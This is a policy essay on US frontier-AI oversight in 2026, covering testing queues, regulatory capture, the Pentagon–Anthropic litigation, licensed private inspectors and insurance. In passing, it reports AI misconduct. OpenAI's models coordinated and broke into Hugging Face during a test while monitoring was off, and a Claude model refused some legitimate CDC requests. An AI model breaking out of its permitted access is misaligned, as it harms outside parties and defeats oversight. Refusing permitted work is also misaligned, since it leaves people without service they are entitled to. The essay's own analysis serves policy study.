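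None of this funding would require a developer to hand over a model. The Federation therefore wants the government to examine whether it needs new powers, such as the right to access models for safety tests and to issue subpoenas after an incident. H.R. 9363 would make CAISI harder to abolish but leave its work largely unchanged.

### When the tester misses the deadline

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require a CAISI evaluation before the release of the most capable models. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or time, developers could "deploy without penalty". Khan (2026) objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded.

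Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and the law requires a government body to test each model within eight weeks of submission. If a thorough test occupies one team for six weeks, a team can finish eight tests in a 48-week working year. Three teams could therefore do 24, more than the 20 the law requires.

But competing developers have a reason to launch at about the same time. If all five submit a model at the start of each quarter, three teams test the first three and finish in week six. The teams cannot finish the other two before week 12, so the developers of those two may release them untested in week eight.

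| Number of test teams | Untested releases a year if submissions are evenly spaced | Untested releases a year if all five submit together each quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Five teams would catch everything, but each would have nothing to test for half the year, which would be hard to justify to a budget committee. A 12-person team would cost $4.2 million a year at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per person. CAISI's appropriation would pay for two such teams if the agency did nothing else, and the $20 million in H.R. 9363 would pay for four.

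The agency could also meet the deadline by testing less. If it cut each test to three weeks, three teams could test all five models by week six. Every model would then be released with a completed evaluation, and the public could not easily tell that the agency had halved the testing.

Khan suggests that a missed deadline should by default lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. With six extra weeks, the three teams in the example would finish the last two models in week 12, just before the next batch arrived, so all 20 releases would get a full test. However, two developers each quarter would get their results six weeks after their rivals, and someone would have to decide which two.

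When a testing agency has too few testers to finish a review by the deadline, the rules can either permit release automatically or extend the review. Automatic permission exposes the public to untested models, and a developer that dislikes scrutiny benefits from a small agency. An extension delays developers' releases instead, which gives them a reason to lobby for a well-staffed agency.

Without a deadline like the one in OpenAI's clause, however, an administration could block a company it disliked by leaving its model in the queue. Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers is a legitimate aim. OpenAI also wanted Congress to fund CAISI properly first and make the tests compulsory only once CAISI could carry them out. But Congress sets budgets every year, and a later cut would in effect make the tests optional again without a repeal.

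The order of the steps matters for the same reason. OpenAI's plan would also displace state laws on the same dangers. Congress can do that with one vote, while CAISI would need years to hire staff and work out how to measure risks such as a model's ability to improve itself. If Congress displaced the state laws first, California's law would lose its force before the federal tests worked.

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model even if a test finished on time and found it dangerous, as long as the developer published the findings and its response. The developer would remain liable for severe harm, but a lawsuit could not undo that harm. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The staffing problem would remain, because the government would have to complete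 a test before it could fail a model.

Both the queue and the deadline start when a developer is ready to release a model to the public, which would have been too late for the models that broke into Hugging Face. Under OpenAI's plan, private organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess such models, and CAISI would also have to find staff to certify those organisations.

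## Capture, favouritism and unwritten rules in government oversight

Advocates of government oversight take for granted that a government with enough testers would act on their findings, and would do so in the public interest. Economists have doubted this for more than fifty years, and the US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 gave critics on the left and the right new reasons to doubt it.

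### How an industry bends its own regulation

In 1971 the economist George Stigler proposed that regulation mainly promotes private interests. He was arguing against the older public-interest theory, which holds that governments regulate for the general welfare. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* associates that theory with the economist Arthur Pigou. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts towards the interests of the regulated industry. This can happen without bribery, simply because some groups have more reason than others to pay attention to regulation.

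Suppose a safety rule is worth $3 a year to each of 100 million people and costs each of five developers $40 million a year. The public gains $300 million and the developers lose $200 million, so the rule is worth having. But each developer would pay up to $40 million a year to stop it, while hardly anybody will write to a legislator over $3, so the legislator hears from five well-prepared companies and almost no voters.

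An industry may also want regulation, because rules can keep newcomers out. If a compulsory test cost $5 million per model, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a start-up with ten employees might give up. So a large developer can favour strict rules for reasons unrelated to safety.

Regulators of frontier AI also depend on the industry for information, because developers control access to unreleased models and employ many of the people who could explain test results. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to design a testing framework "with AI developers". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order mentioned no other group.

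The usual reply is that capture is a matter of degree. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the distorted rule than with none, and strong when the public would be better off with no rule. If the developers in the example got the rule cut back until it was worth $1 to each person and cost each developer $10 million, its benefits would still exceed its costs by $50 million, so the capture would be weak. If they changed the rule so that it added no safety but kept out rivals and raised prices, the capture would be strong.

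Governments can also design institutions to resist capture. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1974. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues that individual bias and subversion can affect courts as well as regulators, so neither is better in general. How an institution works matters more, for example whether one office holds all the power and whether anybody can contest its decisions. The same standards apply to nonprofits, and OpenAI's foundation would do poorly by them because most of its directors also sit on the company's board. The danger of capture is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer a nonprofit to the state.

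### Money from both sides of the industry

AI companies have spent more on politics in recent years. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 figure. In August 2025, backers including the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that favours a single national policy over separate state laws. It began with more than $100 million committed for the 2026 midterm elections. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

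Stigler's theory includes competition between interest groups, and the public gets some protection when each side faces a well-funded opponent. But both sides received large sums from the industry.

Each side can therefore accuse the other of capture. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in an interview that one company, evidently Anthropic, had helped the Biden administration write its executive order on AI and had been "anointed as a winner". According to Just Security's article, the danger lies in Trump's order instead. It argues that the largest developers may gain more from informal influence over the White House than from a comprehensive law, because they can help write rules that keep smaller competitors out.

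Election results alone could not show whether the money worked, because donors like to back likely winners and because the results don't record when a legislator quietly drops a bill for fear of a hostile campaign. The laws that pass are a better measure. By the autumn of 2026, California and New York had safety laws, though milder ones than their legislatures had first approved, and Congress had not overridden them. This is consistent with weak capture but hard to reconcile with strong capture.

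### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

A government can also fail the public without being lobbied, because it has its own interests. It buys AI, its armed forces use AI, and it wants its country's developers to succeed.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (weapons that kill without human control). The Pentagon did not treat those terms as a security problem at first. It cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

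That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might let somebody sabotage or spy on military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred all companies that did business with the military from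 any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws.

Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave his account in the same interview, transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). He said he had inherited 25 pages of restrictions, including one on battlefield management. He also said that when he asked Anthropic what would happen if he had two minutes to shoot down a Chinese hypersonic missile, he was told to call the company. Michael acknowledges that Anthropic denies this. In a court declaration he gave a less dramatic version, in which the Pentagon would have had to call to get permission for an exception to one of the limits.

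He argues more generally that Boeing does not tell the Pentagon where it may fly a plane. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on. The objection is strongest when the military has no alternative, and Michael said the military relied on a single supplier at the time. Hegseth, however, had told Anthropic that he had many others to choose from.

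Boeing tells its customers how fast and how high a plane can safely fly. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly a similar warning about what its product could not do reliably. The limit on surveillance rested more on a judgement about what a government should be allowed to do, and elected officials have a better claim to make that judgement. But Anthropic was refusing to supply a tool for surveillance, not forbidding the government to carry it out, and it had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

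### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Judges | Rita Lin | Three judges, split 2–1 |
| Law | A military procurement provision from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
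| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Upheld the designation |

Lin found little evidence behind the Pentagon's decision. Its reasons were in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the outcome. He warned in it that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the government later accepted that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon is running it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might sabotage an updated version instead, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before using it.

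The government's conduct also undercut its reasons. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential only days before he called it a danger. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the administration was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin said the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish a critic.

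The appeals court gave the Pentagon more deference on national security. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. A model carries the refusals it learned in training wherever it runs, so this danger exists even if the developer has no access to the model and no bad intentions. A similar problem occurred on a smaller scale in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix it.

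The two judgments also depended on how to read the law. The 2018 act covers anyone who might "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean merely controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, finding that the act dealt with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is able and willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson's warning seems to follow directly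 from the majority's definitions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the far broader measures of 27 February have lost in court.

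The dispute weakens the case for relying on the state alone, even if the appeals court is right about the law. It also shows a limit on private governance, because a board or trust that insists on a safety restriction may have to defy a powerful customer as well as its own investors. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they took effect. The customer is also worse off, because suppliers that have seen Anthropic punished have less reason to admit what their own models cannot safely do.

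### Selling American AI and policing it

The government's wish to promote its own industry creates a less dramatic conflict. In July 2025 Trump set up a programme to sell American AI systems abroad, offering selected companies diplomatic help, faster export licences and better access to federal credit. Less than a year later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that days after signing the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was leading summit talks about giving other countries more access to advanced models.

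Officials who are meant to increase exports have a reason to go easy on a product that sells well. That evidently did not decide the outcome in June, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the sudden withdrawal undermined the export programme. But the department that promotes these exports also houses the government's main AI testing body. The nuclear precedent of 1974 is an argument for moving either the promotion or the testing elsewhere.

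### The framework nobody has published

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but has not published it. Outsiders therefore know it mainly from the June executive order, which outlines the procedure.

1. A developer and the government discuss whether a model under development might be covered. The NSA measures the model's hacking abilities against a classified benchmark and decides.
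2. The government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before any other "trusted partners" receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order does not define who qualifies, how long the partners keep their early access or when the public may use the model.

Just Security's article concludes that a model could stay within this circle indefinitely, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent only 13 days there before its public release in July. Even two weeks can be valuable to a bank that is repairing its software while its competitors have to wait. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that an administration could give the Republican Party a new model before an election and keep it from the Democrats. It also worries that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family has invested.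 It offers no evidence that either has happened, but under secret rules the public might never find out.

The Center calls this a licensing system in all but name. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) does too, though it was written for the libertarian Cato Institute, which usually opposes the regulation that the Center supports. Both argue that after Anthropic's shutdown and OpenAI's limited launch in June, no developer can treat the next request as optional.

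Londoño dislikes the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines before sale and would not want it for AI. But he finds the White House's approach worse in some respects, because the FDA has to decide on technical grounds and companies know how its process works. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in late June that even the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that licensing might be necessary but objects that the government acted after the release, with no agreed threshold, against a company it was already fighting.

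The administration defends the framework as voluntary, which is also how the order describes it. The order presents cooperation with the industry as a way to "strike the right balance between innovation and national security". An official also told Axios in June that Anthropic's model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Keeping the benchmark secret could make it harder for developers to train a model to score low.

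The administration is right that the order does not formally create a licensing requirement. A licence normally requires a company to get permission before it acts and penalises it for acting without permission, and the order does neither. The export controls did both, but they rested on separate legal powers and applied to a single company. The critics, however, are describing how developers now have to behave, so the formal point matters little to their argument. Their evidence is still only two episodes within a month. The clearest evidence against them would be a developer that declined the review, released its model and suffered no consequences.

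The need to keep test questions secret does not explain why the whole framework is secret. An examination board publishes its syllabus, pass mark and appeals procedure while keeping the exam questions secret. The administration could likewise publish who decides, how long a review can last and how it selects trusted partners.

### Safeguards and their limits

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule any restriction. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to do this. Londoño wants limits set by statute, publicly stated reasons and a chance to appeal.

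| Safeguard | The failure it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| Published criteria | Developers cannot know what their models must pass, so officials can hold a disfavoured company to a stricter standard |
| Written reasons | Officials can act on a grudge or a rival's tip and find a justification later |
| Judicial review | Officials exceed their powers or punish a company for its opinions |
| Time limits | An emergency restriction continues because nobody has to decide whether to end it |
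| Congressional override | A president misuses a power that the courts are unwilling to limit |

The Pentagon dispute is good evidence that officials should have to give written reasons. The 2010 law required Hegseth to explain in writing why the exclusion was necessary and why no less intrusive measure would do. Because of that requirement, Lin could compare his explanation with his department's emails and with the arguments its lawyers made later. She could also see that nobody had recorded which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The June export-control letter gave outsiders much less to check.

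Judicial review can be faster than its reputation suggests. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Lin temporarily blocked the measures in her case less than three weeks later. In April, however, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. A statute could make rulings more predictable by stating how much evidence the government needs, instead of leaving each court to decide how far to trust it.

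A congressional override is weaker than it sounds. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot reverse an executive decision just by voting against it, because the president must have a chance to veto the measure. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. Overruling a president who insists on a restriction would normally take two-thirds of both houses. The override would be more effective if combined with a time limit, so that a restriction ended after, say, 60 days unless Congress voted to extend it. The president would then need majorities in both houses to keep the restriction, rather than just over a third of one house to sustain a veto. However, a divided Congress might let the restriction on a truly dangerous model expire.

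These safeguards mostly protect developers from excessive government action, but Stigler's theory predicts that the industry will persuade government to do too little. If officials clear a dangerous model for a company they like, that company will not appeal, and since 1985 US courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress could require officials to publish their reasons for clearing a model as well as for stopping one, along with any objections from their own testers. It could also let an outside body demand a second review. The public would then have some chance of noticing favouritism.

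## Private inspectors licensed by the state

A government with too few testers can set requirements for AI developers and leave most of the inspection to others. Proposals of this kind usually give the work to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to audit or certify developers. The state contributes legal authority, and the IVOs contribute specialists whom the state finds hard to hire.

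### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), when Clark worked at OpenAI and had not yet co-founded Anthropic. In outline, it works like this:

1. The government decides on an outcome, for example a maximum rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods would achieve it.
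3. Every developer has to buy oversight from one of the licensed regulators, but may choose which.
4. The government checks the results and revokes the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

The private regulators compete for clients through their inspection methods. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to detect a dangerous ability can charge less and win more clients. The threat of losing its licence is supposed to keep it from attracting them by going easy on them.

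The fourth step is much harder for frontier AI than for cars. A government can count car crashes every month, but it cannot wait for AI catastrophes before deciding which regulator did a poor job. It has to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires experts of its own, and Leicht fears it would stop hiring them.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for inspection

Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in Hyperdimensional, in which a state legislature would let its attorney general or a commission license private nonprofit bodies. A developer that opted in would undergo a yearly audit against the standards its chosen body had published. In return, nobody could sue it in that state under tort law, which covers civil claims for harm, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It could leave at any time, but would then lose the protection.

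Ball doubts that juries can settle technical questions on which leading experts disagree. He also argues that lawsuits discourage candour, because a developer that discovers an unlikely but terrible danger may keep quiet about it so it can later tell a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

That is a real weakness of liability, but immunity from all tort claims gives up a lot of deterrence to remove it. The developer in the first invented example expected to pay for a tenth of the harm it might cause. Once certified, it would expect to pay for almost none, and only the inspector's standards would discourage an early release. One reader of Ball's essay objected that no set of standards can cover every risk, and that the threat of paying for bad outcomes makes companies look for the risks that the standards miss.

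Ball's longer paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), offers a narrower liability shield that covers only harm from customers' misuse. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could not sue the developer. Hugging Face presumably could still sue over an attack like the one in July 2026, because OpenAI's models broke in during a test and no customer was involved.

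If several inspectors compete, developers may all go to the most lenient one. To counter this, Ball would let the state revoke a negligent inspector's licence, which removes the protection of all its clients at once. He imagines two developers that share a lax inspector. One of them releases a model with a well-known flaw, attackers steal data from hundreds of millions of users, and investigators find that the inspector had agreed to overlook a few problems. Both developers lose their protection. The one that did nothing wrong soon finds another inspector, but the one that released the flawed model may not.

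This gives developers a reason to avoid an inspector with a bad reputation. But there are so few frontier developers that one inspector might cover most of the industry, and an attorney general would hesitate to expose all of them to lawsuits at once.

California considered a scheme like Ball's in SB 813, the bill that Leicht criticised. The state's attorney general would have accredited the inspectors. Fathom supported the bill, but it failed in the 2026 session, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

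Connecticut adopted a more cautious version. Governor Ned Lamont signed the state's broad AI law on 27 May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The law includes a pilot in which companies can earn a seal of approval from state-accredited auditors, or IVOs. The pilot will last four years, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*, and the consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. LawAI explains that certification would help a company in court but not shield it entirely. Injured people would therefore still have some chance of compensation, and the risk of paying it would still give certified companies some reason for caution. But certification may be worth little to a developer that faces lawsuits in 49 other states, unless other states copy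 the law.

### Compulsory inspection under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not leave the choice to the largest developers. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July as the successor to their Great American AI Act draft. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September.

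The bill sets different duties for two sizes of company. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had followed the framework. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework was good enough. California's SB 53 has no such check, which is how OpenAI could file a framework under that law that was weaker than its voluntary one.

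A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license the IVOs. An IVO would get access to a developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, including those on models the developer uses only in-house. At least every six months, it would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get the findings softened before the government saw them. The developer would then have 14 days to respond to the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation.

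The IVO could not stop a model by itself. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would have to give written reasons and state what would end the suspension, requirements that would have spared Anthropic much of the confusion of June 2026.

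A report every six months could easily have missed the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents began to communicate in May and broke in during July. But inspectors with continuing access to the tests might have asked why OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on them. The bill would also require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, but that period begins only when a developer has reason to believe the loss has happened, and OpenAI took about a week to reach that point.

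Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill's flexibility in licensing inspectors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. An endorsement published by Capitol Releases calls outside evaluation a fast way to build capacity beyond "exec branch scrambles". OpenAI also supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer may sincerely want a rule that also binds its rivals, but it may also want the bill for its other provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill would displace state AI laws with no end date, so the states could not step in if federal inspection failed.

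The group also complains that developers would do their own cost-benefit analysis before releasing a dangerous model. The bill asks for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. Suppose a release would bring $5 billion of benefits and a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model fails. If the developer puts the chance at 0.4%, the expected harm drops to $4 billion and the model passes. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. An IVO could dispute the developer's figure, but it would rely on methods it had proposed in its own licence application. So Congress would formally set the outcome, but private experts would make most of the judgement about how much danger is acceptable.

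| | Hadfield's regulatory markets | Ball's scheme | Connecticut's pilot | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No | Yes, the largest |
| Who licenses the inspectors? | The government | A state attorney general or commission | The state's consumer-protection department | An under secretary of commerce |
| What does a developer get for it? | It complies with the law | Protection from some or all tort claims | Some help in court | It complies with the law |
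| Who chooses and pays the inspector? | The developer | The developer | Typically the developer | The developer |

### Why an inspector may go easy on its client

The main objection to all four, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that an inspector dependent on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. LawAI considers this a key design flaw.

Suppose an IVO has two clients, each worth $25 million in profit to it over the coming years. If it writes a harsh report on one of them, it has a 60% chance of losing that client, which is an expected loss of $15 million. If it writes a lenient report, it keeps both clients unless the government finds out and revokes its licence, which would cost it $50 million. The lenient report is therefore more profitable if the chance of losing the licence is below 30%.

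The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to show that it was independent of the AI industry and to disclose its sources of funding. Congress's audit office would report every year on how independent the inspectors were. The bill also forbids any payment that depends on the result of the annual audit, which checks whether a company follows its own framework. But an inspector that fears losing next year's contract could be lenient even without a bonus.

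The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard. The IVO could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This is a clever rule because it gives inspectors a reason to put every serious weakness in writing. But the government can apply it only after learning that a model fell short, and it may learn that from a disaster.

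Lawsuits would do little to keep inspectors careful. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. One argument for this immunity is that a single judgment could bankrupt a firm of 50 people, so few would take the job without protection. But an inspector who was merely careless would risk only the licence.

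Accounting firms are also paid by the companies they inspect, though they have far more clients. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, which was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue but mattered much more to its Houston office. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts. An IVO with two clients would depend on each of them far more than Andersen depended on Enron. After Enron's collapse, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of each company's independent directors, but companies still pay. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

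### The experiment in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide the best evidence on what happens when someone other than the inspected company chooses and pays the inspector. The state requires plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. The board can fine a plant, cut off its electricity or close it.

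*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the board on 473 plants. About half kept the existing system, in which each plant picked and paid its own auditor. The other half, chosen at random, got a system with four changes.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
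- Auditors got a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant could not pay less for a bad report.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated about a fifth of the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just under the limit, which suggests that some auditors wrote down whatever number would pass.

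Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some of them also worked for plants in the comparison group, and they reported less truthfully there. So the problem was mainly the incentives, not a shortage of honest or competent auditors.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This fits the board's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Plants slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report, and they changed less. Truthful audits reduced pollution because a public authority read them and might close a plant in response.

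We cannot tell from the experiment exactly how much each change contributed, because the first three were introduced together. A government that copied only the central fee could not count on the same result. Gujarat found the results persuasive enough to adopt random assignment in 2015.

### What Gujarat's rules would look like for AI

In the invented example of the IVO with two clients, random assignment and a fixed fee would remove the $15 million cost of a harsh report. Leniency would then lose the IVO money on average, even if it carried only a 1% chance of losing the licence.

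Even an agency as small as CAISI could manage back-checks. If five developers each received two IVO reports a year, a government team that repeated a fifth of the work would redo two assessments, far fewer than the 20 releases it would have to test in the earlier example of a government testing queue. The bill already allows extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, so the under secretary could start without amending it. Checking a few reports closely would also keep some officials in practice, which partly answers Leicht's concern.

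The bill would need new wording to allow random assignment, because it requires each developer to retain an IVO itself. Congress could pay the IVOs from a common fund financed by fees on developers, whom the bill already charges for registration.

But an AI assessment is harder to repeat than a soot measurement. Two honest teams can reach different conclusions about a model because one built better software around it, so a back-check would have to compare methods and records as well as scores. Because there are only a handful of developers, an inspector would soon inspect the same company again, and might hope to work there one day. An inspector assigned by lot may also know the developer's systems less well than one that has studied them for years, though assignments of two or three years would help.

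A developer's nonprofit could choose the inspector instead. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the right to information but no known oversight staff, and a licensed IVO that answered to it would partly fill that gap. The committee also has a stricter duty than the company's managers, so it would have less reason to want a lenient inspector. This arrangement would suit OpenAI and perhaps Anthropic, whose trust could ask the directors it elects to choose the inspector, but it would not help at Google or Meta.

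Fathom now wants inspection to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, as it explains in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It leaves open whether there should be one IVO or several, but accepts that a competitive market fits the voluntary part more naturally. This is a significant concession because competition was one of the original attractions of regulatory markets. A single inspector could not lose a client to a more lenient rival, but developers would also have nowhere else to go if it was slow or unfair.

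Connecticut could use its pilot to test whether AI inspectors skew their reports as Gujarat's auditors did, though most applicants would probably be smaller than OpenAI. If enough companies applied, the state could assign inspectors at random to half of them and let the rest choose their own, then have an independent team repeat a sample of the assessments from both groups.

### Compulsory insurance

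LawAI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misses a danger has to pay for the damage, which gives it a stronger reason to want accurate information than an inspector that may lose its licence. LawAI describes how car insurers came to act as private regulators, for instance by offering safety training and fitting devices that record how people drive. They did this to reduce claims, lower their prices and win customers.

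Developers would still choose their insurer, but an insurer that ignored risks to win customers could lose its own capital. Insurers might also hire IVOs and choose them for their rigour. According to Fortune (2026), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, has founded a nonprofit institute to promote audits of frontier AI. He also thinks that insurers, investors or large customers could push developers to accept audits even without a law. His institute's funders include an AI insurance company, which would gain if he is right.

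Insurance works best for losses that an insurer can afford to pay. A $1 trillion disaster would use up roughly all the capital that American property and casualty insurers hold, so a law would have to require much less cover, which this example sets at $10 billion. The table assumes that half a year of testing costs the developer $500 million in lost profit, as in the first invented example, and cuts the chance of harm by four-fifths.

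| | $1 trillion disaster, 1% chance | $10 billion loss, 10% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer's expected payout without testing | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Insurer's expected payout with testing | $20 million | $200 million |
| Most that testing could take off the premium | $80 million | $800 million |
| Would the lower premium pay for the delay? | No | Yes |

The insurer would press hard for tests to prevent the smaller loss. It would care far less about the disaster, because it pays the same $10 billion whether the damage is $10 billion or $1 trillion. Congress could raise the required coverage, but not beyond what insurers can pay.

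Insurers also lack the information to set a fair price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards they describe exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, as car insurers did with millions of accidents.

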